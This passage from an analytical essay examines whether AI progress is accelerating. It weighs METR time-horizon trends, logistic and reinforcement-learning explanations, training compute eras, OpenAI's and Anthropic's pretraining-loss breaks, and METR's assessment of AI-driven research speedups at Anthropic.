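The AI Futures Project has since become more confident. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. They infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a speedup the original scenario placed five months later. All of them now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means a system that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff.

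Their reading explains why one might expect growth to keep speeding up, which can't be explained by a curve alone. But growth is faster than exponential only if its rate keeps rising, and a single increase is just a break in the trend. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, is too wide to show whether the rate has kept rising.

### A logistic curve with its midpoint in the past

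AI may instead have already passed its period of fastest growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and put its midpoint, where growth is fastest, at June 6, 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a logistic curve, but found a midpoint far in the future.

The two groups' standard methods weight errors differently. Kwa and colleagues fit their trend to the logarithm of the horizon, where a 10% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes, so a 10% error for GPT-5, at 137 minutes, counts about 640 times as much as one for GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. Their curve is therefore determined mostly by a few models from late 2024 and 2025, whose horizons, measured in minutes, rose in nearly a straight line.

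The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, and METR's exponential had one of 340. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, because they chose the logistic curve to minimize this error and METR did not choose its exponential that way. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

Later models have ruled out the logistic curve with a midpoint in June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint. The best models in the spring and early summer of 2025 had horizons between an hour and a half and two hours, so a midpoint in June implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that in November 2025, with 4.8 hours on METR's original tasks. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, about five hours, is above it.

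The paper's main argument is more interesting than that fit. Ge and colleagues suppose that a model's horizon is the product of two technologies, roughly

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

with each following its own logistic curve. On this account, base ability began to level off just as reasoning took over, and the handover made the whole series look exponential. Their estimated midpoints are November 21, 2024, for base ability and June 6, 2026, for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

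At its midpoint, reasoning has reached half its final value, so its growth after June 2026 could not have doubled the horizon, and base ability would have had little left to add. Extending METR's long-run trend from Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about 11 hours for July 2026. The two-technology forecast could hardly have reached the horizon of a working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. However, Faisal's figure is approximate and comes from METR's newer tasks.

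Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of several logistic curves with equally spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, the product grows at the combined rate of all its parts. Each technology then stops contributing as it matures, so growth on a logarithmic scale slows step by step. Equal, staggered technologies would therefore produce lengthening doubling times, which is a problem for the theory because METR's became shorter. The fitted model can avoid this result because its two curves may differ in steepness and reasoning starts contributing only when the first reasoning model appears.

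None of this rules out a ceiling on growth. Ge and colleagues present their account as a plausible alternative and leave open whether further breakthroughs will come. But allowing for new breakthroughs also makes the general thesis hard to test, because its defenders can attribute any continued growth to one.

### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

A third forecast is that the faster pace since 2024 is real but will fade in 2026 or 2027. When companies began to train reasoning models, reinforcement learning used only a small share of their training compute, so they could expand it quickly at little extra cost. If the share starts at 1%, two tenfold increases use up the whole original budget. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget does, and growth in the horizon should slow from about tenfold a year to something like the threefold seen before 2024.

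This view would explain why the gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where companies can most easily apply the method. It also doesn't assume a ceiling on ability. Epoch AI's six-month tests can't rule it out, because a temporary boost looks the same as a lasting one until it ends.

The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, the rate that was predicted to end. But part of the forecast period remains, and AI's help with research could offset a decline in the gains from reinforcement learning.

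The simplest way to check all these forecasts is to extend the old trends to autumn 2026. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours in November 2025 and uses the three doubling times that METR (2026) reported in January.

| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 52 hours |

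The reported figure of about 40 hours, a working week, falls between the two faster forecasts and is nearly three times the slowest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours even by the end of December. The newer data clearly favor a trend fitted to recent years over one that goes back to 2019. They do not distinguish a steady exponential from one whose growth rate is still rising, because a modest error in the 40-hour figure would change which of the two fits better.

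### Benchmark tasks and work inside AI companies

A forecast that is correct about a benchmark could still predict useful work poorly. Ramez Naam's November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the benchmark trends with figures from AI companies on tasks their own researchers gave to AI agents. He puts the 80% success horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's data are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. By his reckoning, the original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too high.

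OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with an unclear outcome. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI then published estimates of how often agents finished tasks unaided, shown in the first two rows below. The other rows apply METR's logistic formula to these estimates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

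| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's, though partly by luck. He also had data on shorter tasks, and he raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

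Naam also argues that the gap is growing, but the amount of growth depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The implied 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months, much more slowly than any of the benchmark trends. The 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. At METR's current pace it would have risen 3.8-fold, so the gap at 50% also widened, but only by about half. The 50% estimates are more reliable, because estimating the 80% horizon requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table.

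The 80% time horizon may be growing slowly because of failures that have little to do with task length. If unclear instructions or broken tools spoil 15% of all attempts, even a perfect agent succeeds only 85% of the time, and a few ordinary mistakes on short tasks keep the 80% horizon low. Such failures still matter to anyone delegating work. Marcus had objected months earlier that a 50% success rate is a poor measure of reliability, which has long been a central weakness of these systems.

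Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may also come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If those were the only two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring from a half to three quarters would lift overall success from 52% to 66% even if the models did not improve. If researchers come to trust the agents and give them harder tasks of the same length, the success rates can instead understate the improvement.

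Some of Naam's gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may need only a tenth as long. Naam acknowledges this and adds that the *AI 2027* forecasters had expected a large difference between benchmark times and real ones. A tenfold correction would reduce his 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold.

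In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited the rapid growth of METR's series and the ECI as evidence that transformative AI is near. The chart is a good answer to anyone who takes a benchmark horizon as the length of real projects that AI can complete, but a weaker answer to the argument from growth rate. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace, and Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon cover that distance. His stronger claim is that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's figures support this claim, but they cover seven months at one company.

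Open-ended research may be a different kind of gap. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents worked for six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. The agents abandoned promising ideas after trying them on poor or synthetic data, stuck with weak ones despite criticism, and spent less than half of their budget for AI use. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI's work. But the agents had time and money left when they failed, so longer runs alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

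## Training compute and pretraining loss

Researchers have reported dramatic breaks in both training compute and pretraining loss. These measures come from an earlier stage than benchmark scores and records of delegated work, which describe finished models.

### Eras of training compute

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, which estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute rose by a factor of 300,000 between AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have produced about a sixfold rise. A 2019 addendum extended the data back to 1959 and described two eras, with growth close to Moore's law until 2012 and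 the 3.4-month doubling afterward.

Growth fell behind the trend almost at once. The trend implied that the largest run would grow more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, which came out in mid-2020, but by OpenAI's figures GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations is right, GPT-4 used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend implied more than 500,000 times as much. A line through AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero alone gives nearly the same doubling time as the published fit, and AlphaGo Zero was an extreme case because it learned by playing millions of games against itself.

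Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues assembled a longer record in 2022, with estimates for 123 milestone systems. Their paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, gives these doubling times:

| Era | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952 to 2010 | About 20 months |
| Deep learning | 2010 to 2022 | About 6 months |
| Large-scale models | Late 2015 to 2022 | About 10 months |

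Sevilla and colleagues chose the boundaries from the chart and the history of the field, without searching over break dates and comparing the best one with a corrected critical value. This matters little for the first boundary, because the growth rate more than tripled and stayed high for over a decade. The exact year is less certain, since OpenAI had dated the same change to 2012.

The 2015 boundary, by contrast, marks a level shift in one part of the field. Large-scale systems such as AlphaGo used 10 to 100 times as much compute as their contemporaries, but compute then grew more slowly for large-scale systems than for others. Some of the gap also comes from how Sevilla and colleagues sorted the systems. They identified large-scale systems by how far their compute exceeded that of other systems from the same period, and dividing any set of points into high and low groups produces two separate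 trend lines.

Epoch AI has since estimated that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. But the largest runs no longer necessarily produce the best models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would put the largest run at about 6 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026, at least 60 times as many as most of those Claude models took. Anthropic credits better algorithms, though it still needs enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

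### Why loss should fall more and more slowly

An empirical formula, or scaling law, connects compute to pretraining loss:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

In the equation L = E + A·C^(−α), L is the model's log-perplexity and C is its training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A·C^(−α) is the reducible loss. A sets the size of the reducible loss and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate both by training many models of different sizes. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues published an influential fit in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It implies an α of about 0.15 when a developer splits compute sensibly between a larger model and more training text. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the reducible loss.

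Suppose the floor is 0.5, the loss starts at 0.9 and compute grows fivefold every year.

| Year | Compute | Loss | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 | |
| 1 | 5 | 0.814 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.747 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.694 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.652 | 0.042 |

The general rule follows from differentiating the formula. If compute grows exponentially at rate g, the reducible loss is proportional to e^(−αgt), and so

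dL/dt = −αg(L − E)

A steady research program removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss each year, so the yearly drop shrinks and the loss curve flattens.

Better algorithms act like extra compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* examines 231 models and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in actual compute, this means effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. Loss therefore falls more each year than it would from growth in actual compute alone, but the yearly falls still shrink over time in the same way.

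The loss can therefore start falling seven times as fast only if the growth rate of effective compute has risen more than sevenfold, or if the earlier decline was much slower than ordinary scaling would have produced.

### The break in OpenAI's losses

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a hinge regression to the series for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They note that standard scaling laws predict a slowdown.

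In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own losses. He also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses the figures from 机器之心, plus the two earliest losses from OpenAI.

| Model | Release | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | |
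| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | Unreleased | 0.732 | |

The change in slope is too large to be ordinary noise in a fit, but the sevenfold ratio of the new slope to the old one is sensitive to small errors because the old slope is so small. If the loss had fallen by 0.04 a year before 2026, the recent slope would be a fourfold acceleration. METR's range for the ratio is about 4 to 10.

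METR also noted that the ECI shows no acceleration of similar size. From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points in 11 months while the loss barely changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points in 19 months while the loss fell by 0.141. Much of the earlier gain came from reinforcement learning, which log-perplexity does not capture. So the loss series does not reflect most of the progress of 2024 and 2025, and the fall in 2026 did not make capability grow seven times as fast.

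Cotra and Denain prudently left the internal model out of their fit, since the other models are plotted at their release dates and this one had none. At the fitted pace, loss would reach the internal model's 0.732 about ten weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI releases the model around then, it will be on the new trend. An earlier release would make the trend steeper.

### Measurement artifacts

Some of the bend may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the series does not correct for the new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token covers more text, so an equally good model has a loss per token about 5% higher. At a loss of 0.9, that is an increase of 0.045, equal to two years of progress at the old slope. The change could have hidden some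 of the improvement after GPT-4, but it can't explain the steep fall in 2026, which came almost two years later.

Microsoft's MAI-2 base model provides a partial check on the recent values. It had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text with the same tokenizer, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones with a loss well below GPT-4's. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the text instead of by the number of tokens.

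The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the chart's overall shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set makes every value less certain, but because all the models are tested on the same text, many of the errors are shared and cancel out when models are compared.

Dating models by their release can also distort how fast loss seems to fall. If two base models finish pretraining a year apart, and the company takes eight months to release the first but three months to release the second, the releases are only seven months apart and the loss seems to fall 1.7 times as fast as it did. Shrinking delays could exaggerate the acceleration considerably, but only a very large change in them would produce a factor of seven.

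The long flat stretch also includes releases with similar base models. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have the same loss to three decimal places. Such releases add points to the old trend but are not new attempts at better pretraining, so they are weak evidence of how fast pretraining could have improved.

### Larger runs and delayed research

GPT-4.5 makes the break look less sudden. OpenAI had reached a loss of 0.876 with that model by February 2025, then went back to base models with higher losses, and GPT-5.5 was only about level with GPT-4.5. The first part of the fall in 2026 therefore returned the loss to a level OpenAI had already reached. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.07 a year, three times the old slope.

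One reason for the retreat was doubt about scaling. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that reports in late 2024 had declared scaling dead, and that the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this. Another reason was that large models were expensive to run. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov predicted that OpenAI would have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough of Nvidia's newer server racks, which he expected in mid to late 2026. Those racks have larger shared memory, so they can serve big models cheaply. The loss turned down somewhat earlier than he forecast, but the forecast deserves weight because he made it before anyone outside OpenAI had seen the data.

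gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, draws on the same history to criticize METR's analysis. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud in much the same terms. Spud arrived around March 2026, near the bend in METR's chart. In gw's account, spare computing capacity then allowed several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for a big training run, since those usually take three or four months. gw does not claim to have proved this account, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

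The scaling law can show whether such a backlog would be large enough. METR's fit implies that the loss stood near 0.88 at the break, so it fell by about 0.12 by the time of GPT-6.2 Astra. With α at 0.15, the increase in effective compute needed for that fall depends on the unknown floor:

| Assumed floor | Increase needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 12-fold |
| 0.6 | 40-fold |

Two missed years of fivefold growth amount to a 25-fold increase, before counting any better algorithms. At Epoch AI's historical rate, those would supply another factor of eight. A backlog is therefore sufficient to explain the fall under any of these floors. (The value of α comes from other models and other text, so the figures are only rough.)

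Anthropic's losses also suggest that a general advance in pretraining methods did not cause OpenAI's break, since such an advance would be expected to produce a bend of similar size in a competitor's released models. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only percentage changes are worth comparing. Among Anthropic's released models, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 7% a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 that autumn, or roughly 9% to 12% a year. Three unreleased models continue the decline, the best of them at 0.225. 机器之心 describes the recent drop as a sharp downward turn after a flat stretch in which three Sonnet models in a row stayed at 0.279. Compared with the whole period since Claude 1, though, the pace less than doubled, while OpenAI's went from about 2% a year to 18%.

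### Help from AI

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI knows far more than outsiders do about where its ideas came from, but it did not publish evidence for this split. Its account is close to gw's, except that OpenAI allows that AI's share may be growing.

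METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration and identifies AI assistance as the most likely main cause.

One public test suggests that AI agents were still weak at pretraining research in the first half of 2026. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements since May 2024 had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models a highly optimized version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup.

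The speedrun shows how quickly people can improve pretraining at a small scale without much help from AI. It doesn't test the larger runs that determine OpenAI's loss, and stronger models have appeared since. But it makes heavy automation an unlikely explanation for a break that began in February.

The feedback from AI to pretraining could still become strong. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has described a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, a lower loss makes better models, and better models produce more clever ideas. OpenAI thinks many pretraining advances could conceivably come in rapid succession as soon as 2027. It draws an analogy with mathematics, where results came suddenly, but concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments. This seriously limits the analogy, because a promising pretraining idea may need several training runs at increasing scale before anyone knows whether it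 works, while a proof can be checked without any.

More data should help distinguish these explanations. A backlog runs out, so if it caused most of the break, the loss should return to a slower decline once OpenAI has caught up. If the steep decline lasts through several more generations without a matching surge in compute, it would be much harder to explain unless AI contributed to it.

### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

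A gradual fall in loss can make an ability appear suddenly, for the same reason as in the invented ten-step task behind the threshold series. If a task requires getting all 50 independent steps correct, and accuracy on each step is p, the chance of success is p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.97 | 22% |
| 0.98 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 61% |

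If the loss on each step is ℓ = −ln(p), the chance of success is e^(−50ℓ). Every reduction of 0.014 in ℓ doubles that chance, so a linear decline in loss produces exponential growth in the success rate until it gets close to 100%. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers ℓ only from 0.105 to 0.010.

Errors matter less in real tasks, because a model may notice one and go back. OpenAI's 0.76 also can't be used in the formula, because it doesn't measure accuracy on the steps of any particular task. It is an average over all kinds of tokens in a codebase, including many where several continuations would be equally good.

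Researchers had argued about sudden abilities long before OpenAI published its losses. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

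Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that the jumps come from the scoring. An exact-match score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so a model's expected score is roughly the product of its chances of getting each digit right. When the researchers scored arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, had appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and an all-or-nothing grade for multiple choice. The researchers also chose scores harsh enough to make image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

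Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on several BIG-Bench tasks improved well before accuracy did, but they doubted that scoring could explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper by Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues, gives some support to that doubt. Du, Zeng and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on a range of tests, whatever their size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even under scores that give partial credit.

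Scoring therefore explains many, perhaps most, sudden abilities, but not all. Even a jump that depends on the scoring can matter to users, because a program that fails to run or a proof with a gap may be useless to them. But such a jump is poor evidence of an inflection point in research, because it can happen without any change in how fast the loss falls.

OpenAI's account of its own models lists such thresholds. GPT-3.5 could converse fluently at a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 could reason productively in writing at about 0.91. A burst of mathematical results followed at about 0.76, on open problems that the company had been giving its models for more than a year. Steady improvement could have produced this burst, because each problem is scored as either solved or unsolved and a long proof requires many correct steps.

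This correlation doesn't show that reaching a loss of 0.76 caused the new results. Mowshowitz notes that everything about the models was improving over the same period, so any measure that rose or fell steadily would correlate with the results. Among OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score 12 points worse, because OpenAI had trained only o3 to reason at length. A base model at 0.76 might therefore have solved few of the problems without that training, and one at 0.80 might have solved many of them with better training.

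OpenAI expects the next new abilities to appear at 0.70. At METR's fitted slope, a released model would reach that value about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with nearly three years at the old slope.

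## Company data and discovery rates: is AI speeding up its own development?

OpenAI's losses don't show how much AI contributed to the company's recent progress. METR obtained better evidence at Anthropic, where its staff spent August 12 to October 29, 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up research. METR published a redacted report on November 5.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. Its researchers also read staff surveys and conducted about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes the full list and METR's statement that Anthropic withheld a few items because it considered them too sensitive.

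METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate and the 80% share it attributed to AI very uncertain, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. A German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that most METR staff on the project accepted the twofold estimate, though they still disagreed among themselves.

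The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything nonpublic, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can redo the fit to the benchmark scores, but they can't check the 80% figure, the compute data or the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they relied on redacted material. It acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should.

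There are some reasons to trust that judgment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

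### Anthropic's internal index

The only important evidence left in the report is a chart of scores on Anthropic's index, the AECI. The index uses the same statistical model as the public one, but different data. A third-party summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak and scores on the two indexes aren't interchangeable.

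The internal index covers models the public has never seen, but outsiders can't inspect its benchmarks or tell whether Anthropic trains its models toward them. Benjamin Todd guesses that it contains more coding and agentic work than the public index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he also repeats a claim that Anthropic set the index's scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make every score slightly too high. That error would not affect METR's main result, which is a ratio of two slopes and so doesn't change when the scale is stretched or shifted.

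Anthropic measures acceleration by the ratio of two fitted slopes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview shows how much this ratio can depend on the date of the break:

| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 | 4.28 |

If the break is placed at Opus 4.6, the later slope is calculated from two models released two months apart. An error of 2 points in either score would change the slope by 12 points a year.

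METR had more models to work with by October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's ratio of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models. Nearly every version gave a ratio of about two, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

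These checks don't test the baseline, and METR lists the baseline among its reasons for doubt. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15.5, a slope of 28.8 would be 1.4 times the normal pace.

### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

METR's fit has a bend in October 2025 and no jump, but Mythos Preview looks like a jump. By Anthropic's figures, it was almost six points above the old trend in April 2026, while Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only about one point above it. Faster research across the company should have lifted both models. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use, so Todd infers that it was about five times as large. A much larger model can bring a gain that the company can't repeat every few months.

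*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez summarizes, made a similar correction.

| Interpretation of the scores | New slope divided by old slope |
|---|---|
| One bend in October 2025, no jump (METR) | 1.9 |
| Jump at Mythos Preview and a steeper slope from then on (dprkay) | 1.63 |
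| Jump at Mythos Preview and a steeper slope ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69 |
| One-time jump from a larger training run (Ord) | 1.4 |

Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a jump as the only explanation, and dprkay accepts this. The Indian Express lists three of these models, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. dprkay infers from the dates that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their pretraining with models already released, so the three may count as fewer than three independent observations.

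dprkay's trend for the Opus models alone rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Both trends can't continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay thinks the Opus models are catching up because Anthropic can now train them on the outputs of Mythos. If so, part of their recent rapid improvement is temporary.

METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this may not rule out a jump in compute. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with much less compute than the long-run trend allowed, as dprkay suggests, Mythos Preview could have used far more than they did and still been on trend.

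Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic left visible. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. That is a fair defense of METR's reasoning, but outsiders can't use evidence they can't see to choose between 1.4 and 1.9. The visible scores support some change of slope but don't determine its size. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently.

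### When one company overtakes another

A chart of the best score from any company can bend even if no company has changed its pace. In this invented example, company A gains 10 points a year and company B gains 20, but B starts 20 points behind.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 140 | 140 |
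| 4 | 140 | 160 | 160 |

The frontier's slope doubles in year 2, when B catches up. A hinge regression would correctly detect this break, even though no research breakthrough happened that year.

The growth rate of a total can also rise as its faster-growing parts make up more of it. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate moved toward Anthropic's as its share of the total grew.

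A company that is behind may also double its pace for a year, catch up with the leader and then slow down, without changing the growth rate at the frontier. This may have happened at Anthropic, which was behind on the index before Mythos Preview. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic was catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to undermine it, but ended up convinced.

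In the blogger nostalgebraist's view, OpenAI and Anthropic have each had one break of roughly twofold, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so Anthropic's may come from the same change in training methods, made later. If so, OpenAI's break would be a precedent for a doubling that happened without help from AI. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the 2024 acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to speed up researchers.

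Scores for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's index fit this theory fairly well. From GPT-4o to o3, when OpenAI adopted reasoning training, the score rose at 24 points a year, not far below Anthropic's recent pace. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the rise slowed to 17 points a year.

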